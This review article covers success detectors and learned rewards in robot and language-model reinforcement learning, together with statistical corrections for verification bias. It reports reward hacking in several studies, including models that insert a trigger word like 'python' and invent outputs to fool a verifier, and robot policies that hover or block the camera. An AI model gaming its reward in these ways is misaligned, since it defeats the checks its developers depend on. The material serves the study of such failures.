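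They made their predictions in advance for a stacking task in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. As noted earlier, wrong stacks mostly replace correct ones in this task. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer scored stacks higher if they used the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The rule therefore predicted more wrong stacks only if the decoy was in that position.

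| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third arrangement, training mixed the two decoys. Robometer distinguished the blue cube well from the target, which outweighed its bias towards the second position. All three predictions were correct. In the two arrangements without an increase, success reached 88% and 84%. Swapping the two cubes was enough to turn a harmful reward into a useful one, and in the second arrangement Robometer's position bias happened to favour the correct cube.

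The researchers also ran a restricted kind of training, in which the algorithm could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one drawer run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This resembles the late stage of the peg example. Across 26 such settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The predictions used the gain in reward that each run had achieved, so they were not true forecasts.

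### A check and a repair

A developer can use the rule as a check before training by running the starting policy, labeling each outcome, scoring the recordings with the proposed reward, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the outcomes they could replace. This took Luo and colleagues 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of what one training run needs. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they ran it before training in seven.

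The nine studies share two tasks, and eight of them use some version of Robometer, so their results are not independent. The check also works only for failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has labeled separately. In the tray experiment, the label "hover" covered both the visible and the hidden cases, so an average over all hovers could have concealed the problem.

The wrong object's movement had raised the scores of wrong-object failures, so the researchers removed it from the videos to repair the reward. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the video again, and gave it to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer when the instruction named a different object, the new video showed that drawer in its starting position. The average score of wrong-object failures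 fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes hardly changed.

Three drawer runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the video again without moving the objects back did not help. Training with zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved reduced successful drawer attempts from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

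The repair needs a simulator but no outcome labels. It addresses only errors that involve unnamed objects, so it would not reveal the gap under a hovering cube.

The researchers also tested a solution that requires labels. They trained a small classifier on attempts labeled by the simulator, including attempts by policies that had trained against learned rewards. Six runs that started from the second policy and used this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

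### Trials on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and tested the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each row below covers 120 trials. For the trained policies, this means 40 trials for each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
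| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with the repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained with the simulator's reward, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The differences in success among the trained policies are too small to interpret. The trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they do not test training in the real world.

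Robometer also made this error on real videos of the starting policy, where its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts. The check would therefore have been a reason not to use it with real images either.

### When only the predicted reward rises

In the drawer experiment, training against a flawed reward still brought some real improvement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that brought no real improvement. A simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Its only reward during practice was the judgment of Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted with a short description of the task. Over five seeds, the robot collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

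Gumbsch and colleagues set up this run to make the effect easy to see. The detector judged the attempt after every time step, so a policy that found a position the detector wrongly accepted could stay there and keep collecting rewards. In their main experiments, the detector judged only the end of each attempt.

They had also measured the detector's accuracy on clips cut from three successful demonstrations. It accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended too early and only 0.6% of those in which the nut was already in place. Its specificity was therefore about 95%, but Youden's J was −0.05 because it was more likely to accept an unfinished task than a finished one. A policy trained with such a detector has no incentive to finish the task. The clips came from demonstrations, so they don't show how often the detector accepted the trained policy's own failures.

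To improve the detector, Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the task description repeatedly, and kept a new version only if it scored better on the labelled clips. The score gave specificity 100 times as much weight as sensitivity. For a task of moving a can, the false-positive rate on the clips fell from 26% to zero, while sensitivity fell from 100% to 69%. Policies trained with the rewritten descriptions generally did better. In a single real-robot task, putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well over three seeds as policies rewarded according to the gripper's measured position.

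With so few demonstrations, a rewritten description can include irrelevant details. One version for closing a box also required the robot to lift the box off the table. Policies trained with it still reached a similar success rate, so a wrong description does not always lower the success rate.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem across 40 tasks, 34 of them simulated. Each policy started with random movements and learned only from a model's estimates of its progress. For each task, they compared true success with perceived success, the model's highest progress estimate during an attempt. They classified a failure as reward hacking if perceived success was high but true success was low. If both were low, they concluded that the reward had been too weak or noisy to learn from.

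When GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models supplied the reward, most failures were reward hacking. The models might score a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as a grasp. The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, mostly failed by giving too little reward. Policies trained with it reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for policies trained with GPT-5. Perceived success is a rough measure, since one brief overestimate can raise it as much as a lasting one. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to exploit.

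Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each a main cause of error. False positives, in which the model reported a success that had not happened, accounted for 42% of the errors with GPT-5 and 9% with SOLE-R1. Missed brief events, such as a button press, accounted for 14% with GPT-5 and 34% with SOLE-R1.

The detector's training data seem to explain part of this. The researchers had created failures by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations, so the robot carried out the mistakes. When they trained a version of the detector without these failures, reward hacking became much more common, even though the training data still included successful videos with sections played backwards. Policies learned to hover near an object or to block the camera's view of a failure. In this experiment, artificial failures helped the detector judge a policy's own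 mistakes, which RoboReward's benchmark could not show, but reversed video alone was not enough.

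## How much detector error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

The robot experiments covered a handful of tasks, and none of them set the detector's error rates directly. Controlled evidence comes from language models trained to do arithmetic or write code. A program can check their answers at every step of training, so researchers can give the model a deliberately flawed reward and still measure its true accuracy. Papers in this field call whatever supplies the reward a "verifier", which does the same job as a success detector.

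### Random errors slow learning

Rad and colleagues analysed a verifier that makes random errors. It accepts each correct answer with one fixed probability (its sensitivity) and each wrong answer with another (its false-positive rate), whatever else the answer contains.

Their analysis covers a common training method that normalizes rewards within groups. The model answers the same problem several times, and the verifier gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The method then computes an advantage for each answer,

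$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Let $x$ be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share $q = \text{sensitivity} - Jx$ of all answers, so the rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma(x) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The share of wrong answers changes at the rate

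$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\alpha \,\frac{J}{\sigma(x)}\,\big[x(1-x)\big]^2$$

Here $t$ is training time and α is the learning rate. The fraction $J/\sigma(x)$ is the average gap in advantage between a correct answer and a wrong one. One factor of $x(1-x)$ appears because the model learns by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. The other appears because adjusting the network changes a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1. With a perfect verifier, learning is about 12 times slower at a 5% success rate than at 50%.

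Every term except J is positive, so, as in the earlier derivation, wrong answers disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. The size of J affects only how fast this happens, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". At a J of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but reach the same accuracy. This holds only if the model can already solve the problem some of the time.

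An experiment tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test programs' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
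| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at a J of zero, as predicted. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy still differed between verifiers, so they do not show that training with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one.

The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 give different results because $\sigma(x)$ also depends on the error rates. At the starting accuracy, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the equation predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. The equation assumes large groups, and for groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the predicted ratio falls to about 1.25. Above 50% accuracy, the equation predicts faster learning with only false positives. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their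 formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict a better outcome with only false positives.

If the theory applied to robots, even very poor detectors would be good enough for training. The best score on robotic assembly in FailBench's main comparison was a balanced accuracy of 0.60, equivalent to a J of 0.2. A policy trained with that detector would learn slowly but eventually master the task.

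Reinforcement learning can tolerate only so much error, even when the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment in the review, which had a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. A fixed budget turns slower learning into lower final accuracy. A KL penalty has a similar effect because it pulls the model back toward its starting point. Training stops where this pull balances the pull of the reward, so a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to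 where it started.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers' errors are systematic, meaning they depend on something in the question or the answer. A model can learn to trigger or avoid such errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared them with random errors.

Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Errors were added to a perfect verifier, one kind at a time. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums after 500 training steps. Before training, accuracy was 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16% for OLMo3-7B.

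| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
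| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the format that the verifier rejected, then learned arithmetic as usual. The reverse rule, which rejected correct answers without that format, hurt OLMo more and left it at 84.6%.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began close to 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept using English but learned to insert repetitive words that made the software misidentify the language. Both models could avoid the error by changing how they wrote. If a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, no change of style helps, and the model gets no signal from those problems.

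Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, the models quickly learned to produce them, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. More training does not help, because the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from near misses.

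True accuracy collapsed when the trigger word was "python". The model started writing code and then made up the output, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model started its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy leveled off.

A negative J cannot explain the collapse. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its sensitivity was 100% and J could not fall below zero. The equation for random errors treats the model as choosing directly between correct and wrong answers, but training adjusts how the model approaches a problem. Early in training, careful arithmetic earned a reward about one time in five, while an answer containing "python" always earned one. Training therefore replaced the arithmetic with code, and the model stopped giving correct answers.

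### Which false positives cause a collapse?

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain it. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same problem. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

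| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to a collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model stopped using it before it did any damage. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau even when they were rare.

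The run that collapsed had started with a verifier that was good by the usual measures. Its sensitivity was 100%, and its false-positive rate was at most about 15%, because about 13% of all answers contained the phrase. J was therefore at least 0.85, higher than in every noisy run by Rad and colleagues.

Another experiment shows more directly that a lower error rate can lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value and made it accept them on only one side. This reduced the false-positive rate at the start of training, but final accuracy fell, especially for OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors systematically pushed the model towards estimates that were too high or too low.

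False positives do less harm if the model cannot reliably produce them. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. The exceptions were wide ranges and those near 300, the length the model's answers already tended towards. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect.

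The researchers designed all of these errors, and the arithmetic task is simple. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. MBPP is a widely used set of short Python problems, each with about three tests. The tests are leaky: some wrong programs pass them. A related project, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem and catches many of those programs. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems with either the leaky tests or the MBPP+ tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each.

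Zhang preregistered the comparison's main question and its criterion for an acceptable loss in performance. The leaky tests would count as harmless if the loss on new problems was convincingly below 1.5 percentage points. After 400 steps, the model trained with the stricter tests led by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, so the leaky tests met the criterion.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the model improved little with either reward. Its accuracy on the new problems rose by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

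The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the MBPP+ tests, and this share stayed almost flat during training. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the runs for one of them could easily have missed a four-point increase. Zhang audited the false positives from the main experiment and found that only 48% of the programs were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or time limits.

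The leaks were easy to find with an audit before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and calculated what fraction of the programs that passed the leaky tests failed the stricter ones. This fraction predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems the audit flagged, 46% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

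The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded existing errors and did not introduce new ones. The 55 confirmed wrong programs on the problem with the most persistent leak were also all different, and a model that had learned a trick would probably have repeated it.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi argue that the most important property of an error is whether the model can find and reproduce it. The model cannot reproduce random errors, because no feature of an answer makes a false acceptance more likely. These errors weaken the signal without redirecting it, so J alone predicts the direction of learning in most of the random-error experiments.

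The leaky tests make systematic errors, since the same wrong program passes every time. But each leak is specific to one problem, so a program that passes because of it gets no reward on the next problem. A word like "python" works on every problem, so each reward for using it makes the model more likely to use it everywhere. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different tasks and models.

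Some verifiers in use have flaws that work like trigger words. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that tended to accept answers opening with a typical reasoning phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Longer training makes up for the delay that random errors cause, but it also gives a model more time to find an error it can exploit. In an experiment from the review that used a judge with planted biases, models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two. Zhang's runs of 400 and 800 steps were therefore long enough for many such exploits to appear, but they involved only small models and one set of problems.

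The robot failures described earlier resemble trigger words more than leaky tests. The detector misjudges a cube held just below the tray's rim almost wherever the cube is in the tray, and pulling the wrong drawer raised Robometer's score across many starting positions. The policies that Luo and colleagues trained against Robometer still became more successful at the drawer task.

### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

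False positives often do more harm than false negatives, because training draws a policy towards behaviour the detector wrongly accepts and away from behaviour it wrongly rejects. But this depends on whether the policy can reproduce or avoid the errors, and on how often it succeeds.

At the same J, neither random false positives nor random false negatives are always worse. False positives did more harm in the Python experiment, where the model solved few problems. In the arithmetic experiment, where accuracy rose far above 50%, OLMo did worse with false negatives and Qwen did slightly worse with false positives.

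False negatives do the most harm when successes are rare and attempts are limited. Suppose a policy succeeds 5% of the time and practises in groups of eight attempts, and its detector never accepts a failure. If the detector's sensitivity is 90%, about 31% of the groups contain an accepted success. At 30% sensitivity, only 11% do, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups. A language model can make up for this with more attempts, but a physical robot may not have the time.

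Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *OS-Themis* for agents that operate software. They recommend giving up some sensitivity for a higher positive predictive value, but only once sensitivity is already high. Gupta and Joshi list which measure to prioritize as an unsettled question, since some researchers advise putting positive predictive value first and others maximizing J.

The most direct comparison of missed and false rewards outside text comes from an experiment with vision-language rewards, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024). Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents in three game and navigation environments, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They began with a perfect reward for completing each step of a written walkthrough. They then tested one version that left out some of these rewards and another that kept them all but added small false rewards at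 certain locations on the map. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones.

The comparison makes false negatives look less harmful relative to false positives, for two reasons. First, the vision-language reward was added to the game's own reward, so an agent that did not receive it could still learn from the game. Second, removing a given percentage of the rewards is not equivalent to adding false rewards across the same percentage of the map. Huang and colleagues also warn that the extremely sparse rewards in their tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

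The evidence from robots is clearer for false positives than for false negatives. In *Robometer* (2026), the reward model RoboReward often gave full marks when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object. A policy trained on these scores often dropped the corn into the dish rack instead of the pot. *Robometer* presents a rival reward model, but the wrong-drawer results are consistent with its findings. Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward, found both kinds of error in Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave a false positive of 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and a false negative of 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened a drawer.

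Some developers already risk false negatives to avoid false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that its detector accepted too many failures when simply asked for a yes or no, so it counted an attempt as a success only if the detector gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

A stricter cut-off could hinder a policy's improvement by rejecting rare successes that the policy would otherwise learn from. In one task in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), the demonstrations showed a robot grasping a bowl only from the left. The policy trained on them rarely approached from the right, but the reward model rewarded the attempts that succeeded. Reinforcement learning then made this approach consistent and reliable. A detector that rejected those few successes would have removed the reward that reinforced it.

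## What if the true outcomes are unchecked or mislabelled?

In the language-model experiments, a program could check every answer. A robotics laboratory usually relies on people to watch recordings, and they may skip some or misjudge what they see. The measured sensitivity and specificity can then be wrong even if the mix of cases matches the mix in use. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes four such faults in medical studies and the direction in which each usually shifts the results.

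| Fault | What happens | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial verification | Researchers check mostly positive verdicts and leave out the unchecked cases | Too high | Too low |
| Differential verification | The verdict determines which of two reference standards a case gets | Too high or too low | Moves the same way as sensitivity |
| Incorporation | The verdict influences the reference label | Too high | Too high |
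| Imperfect reference standard | Some labels are wrong | Too low if the test's errors are independent of the label errors, usually too high if they are shared | Same as sensitivity |

### Checking mostly the accepted rollouts

Kohn and colleagues' most extreme example of partial verification is a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. The sign had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of only 5%, but that specificity is misleadingly low. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed, and surgeons rarely operated on a child without this pain. The study therefore left out most of the children without it, including nearly all the true negatives.

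Detector studies run the same risk because people have more reason to check accepted rollouts, which earn rewards or enter a training set. Suppose a detector accepts 200 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 800. People check all 200 accepted rollouts and find 150 true successes. They check only 80 of the rejected rollouts and find 10 true successes.

| | Checked successes | Checked failures | Estimated successes | Estimated failures |
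|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (200 of 200 checked) | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Rejected (80 of 800 checked) | 10 | 70 | 100 | 700 |

Using only the checked rollouts, sensitivity is 150/160, or 94%, and specificity is 70/120, or 58%. The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 divides each count by the fraction checked. If $c_+$ is the fraction of accepted rollouts that people checked and $c_-$ the fraction of rejected ones, then

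$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP/c_+}{TP/c_+ + FN/c_-}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN/c_-}{TN/c_- + FP/c_+}$$

Here $c_+$ is 1 and $c_-$ is 0.1, so each checked rejection represents ten rejections. Sensitivity falls to 150/250, or 60%, and specificity rises to 700/750, or 93%. The detector therefore misses 40% of successes and accepts about 7% of failures, whereas the uncorrected figures suggest that it rarely misses a success but accepts many failures.

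The correction is valid only if, among rollouts with the same verdict, the choice of which ones to check is unrelated to the true outcome. A random sample of the rejected rollouts meets this condition. But suppose the operator picked the 80 that looked as if they might have succeeded, and only 14 of the other 720 were successes. The true sensitivity would then be 150/174, or 86%, and the corrected figure of 60% would be further from the truth than the uncorrected one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the condition cannot be checked from the collected data. A roboticist who has kept the recordings can draw the sample at random, unlike doctors, who often have no choice about whom to check because they cannot perform a risky procedure on a healthy patient.

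If more than one detector influenced which rollouts people checked, the same method works separately on each combination of their verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for three screening tests for prostate cancer.

The predictive values need no correction when checking depends only on the verdict. In the example, 75% of accepted rollouts succeeded, and scaling up the rejected ones does not change that figure.

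### Too few missed successes to count

The corrected sensitivity in the example depends heavily on 10 missed successes. Allowing for chance in the sample of 80 gives a 95% range of roughly 47% to 73%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows that the uncertainty can be much greater when a test misses few cases. In one published study of a test for cervical cancer, the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In the paper's simulation of screening 5,000 people and checking 10% of them, the corrected AUROC was as uncertain as in a fully checked study of 100 people.

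The same problem arises early in training. In the first worked example, the detector has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time. The detector rejects 860 of 1,000 rollouts, and only 5 of these are successes. A random check of 80 rejections has a 61% chance of finding none of them, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding one would give 81% and finding two would give 68%, so no possible result is within 9 percentage points of the true 90%.

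If people check only accepted rollouts, they cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity, because they do not know how many successes the detector missed. Singh and colleagues asked for labels on the highest-scoring situations, which was a good way to find false positives but could not measure either rate. People can still compare two detectors' sensitivities by checking every rollout that at least one of them accepts. The ratio of the sensitivities equals the ratio of the confirmed successes each detector accepted, because the unknown total number of successes cancels out. Walter studied the medical version of this problem in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*.

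Researchers often overlook partial verification. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

### Failures that the robot records as successes

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) had a simulated two-armed robot try to pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg into a socket. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a simple check of the robot's joint readings had classified as successes. According to the simulator, 238 of the cube transfers (48%) and 159 of the insertions (32%) had failed. Bedi caused the failures by shifting objects and changing their friction, so these shares are not typical of robots in general.

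The joint check therefore had a positive predictive value of 52% for the cube and 68% for the peg. Its sensitivity and specificity are unknown because the study left out the attempts the check rejected.

Bedi then trained two kinds of classifier to find the failures in this set. One used joint velocities, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image. For the cube, the joint classifier caught 97% of the failures and the image classifier 99%. For the peg, they caught 65% and 94%, based on 48 failures.

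The results for joint data are probably too optimistic. The average velocities of true and false successes differed by as little as one part in a thousand, a difference that sensor noise would hide on a real robot. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movement contained information that another policy's movement might not. The study covers two tasks and one random seed.

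These catch rates are specificities on failures that had already passed the joint check. They are useful for cleaning a dataset of apparent successes, but the rates for all failures may be different.

### Two reference standards for one detector

Kohn and colleagues illustrate differential verification with a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries. The test was whether a patient could fully straighten the arm. Everyone who could not had an X-ray, while most of the others had only a follow-up to see whether problems developed. Some small fractures show on an X-ray but heal without trouble. A patient with such a fracture counted as a correct positive if the arm would not straighten, and as a correct negative if it would. The test could not be wrong about these patients, so both sensitivity and specificity came out too high.

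The same could happen if a person reviews the rollouts that a detector accepts while a sensor scores the ones it rejects. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer to just short of the sensor's threshold, but a person would call the drawer open. The detector would be marked correct whether it accepted or rejected the rollout, because the person would count it as a success and the sensor would score it as a failure. If the sensor scored the accepted rollouts and the person reviewed the rejected ones, the detector would be marked wrong either way, and both rates would come out too low. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

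### When the detector influences the labels

In one of Kohn and colleagues' examples of incorporation, two cardiologists read patients' records, including their chest X-rays, to decide who had heart failure. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mainly shows that the cardiologists had relied on the X-ray.

RoboReward has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 mini helped to select the test examples and was then tested on them. GPT-5 mini's explanations could have influenced the person who reviewed each example. A sound study prevents this by hiding the detector's verdict from labellers. But even if the reviewer had judged independently, the results could favour GPT-5 mini, because Lee and colleagues discarded the examples whose grades seemed wrong instead of correcting them.

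Among the artificial failures, each discarded clip had a grade that GPT-5 mini had approved and the person had not, so discarding these clips removed GPT-5 mini's known mistakes from its own test. The benchmark requires a grade without showing a proposed one, so GPT-5 mini could still make errors, and it did. It would probably have made more if Lee and colleagues had corrected the disputed grades and kept the clips.

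### How label errors limit measured accuracy

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated tests of medical-imaging models in which a language model supplies the reference labels. In one case, 10% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the imaging model being tested is perfect. The labels identify every patient with the disease but have a specificity of 90%, so they also mark 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. The imaging model correctly rejects those 900. Its measured sensitivity is therefore

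$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 900} = 53\%$$

Its measured specificity is still 100%. (The abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but the result would then be 69%.)

This fraction is the labels' positive predictive value. A perfect detector's measured sensitivity cannot exceed it, and its measured specificity cannot exceed the labels' negative predictive value. Small labelling errors therefore matter most when one outcome is rare. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time and labellers mistake 2% of its failures for successes, a perfect detector's measured sensitivity is 72%. When failures are rare, successes mislabelled as failures reduce measured specificity in the same way. A benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures is less affected. If its labels are correct for 90% of each, a perfect detector's measured sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

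Using a robot's own success check as the reference standard can understate a detector's sensitivity, as Bedi's data show. Of the 500 cube transfers that passed the check, only 262 were true successes. A perfect detector would accept only those 262, so its measured sensitivity would be 52%.

Shared errors usually have the opposite effect. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected only 8. The genetic test detected 5 of those 8, so its sensitivity measured against culture was 63%. It was higher because the two methods tended to miss the same infections.

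A detector and a human labeller share errors if they rely on the same camera. Suppose there are 100 successes and 100 failures, and the tray's rim hides the gap under a cube in 20 of the failures. The detector accepts all the successes and these 20 failures, so its specificity is 80%. A labeller with only the same view also marks the 20 as successes. The detector's sensitivity and specificity are then both 100% when measured against those labels. Guan and colleagues could find this kind of error because their labels came from the simulator.

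### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

If no reference standard is reliable, statisticians can treat the true outcome as an unknown, or latent, class and infer it from how several tests agree. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations. Let θ be the prevalence in one population. If the tests' errors are independent once the true state is known, the share of people who test positive on both is

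$$P(+,+) = \theta\, Se_1 Se_2 + (1-\theta)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

where $Se$ and $Sp$ are the tests' sensitivities and specificities. Similar equations give the shares for the other three combinations of results. The four shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent equations. Two populations supply six, enough to solve for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

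The method requires that prevalence differ between the two populations and that each test's error rates be the same in both. The equations also have a second solution, with diseased and healthy swapped, which researchers can rule out if they know that one of the tests is better than guessing.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the newer test missed 3.1% of infections, close to the 3.3% found in an earlier study of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. However, they consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have "unrelated bases", and two skin tests do not obviously meet that condition.

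Success detectors are likely to violate this assumption. Suppose two detectors each accept 90% of successes, with independent errors. The camera cannot show what went wrong in a fifth of all failures, and both detectors accept every one of these. Each also accepts 5% of the other failures, independently, so its true specificity is 76%. For two policies that succeed 20% and 60% of the time, Hui and Walter's equations give a specificity of 98% and success rates of 40% and 70%. The method counts most of the hidden failures as successes because both detectors accept them. The solution fits the data perfectly, so the researcher cannot detect the error from the fit. Modelling the shared errors would require more unknowns than the six equations can determine.

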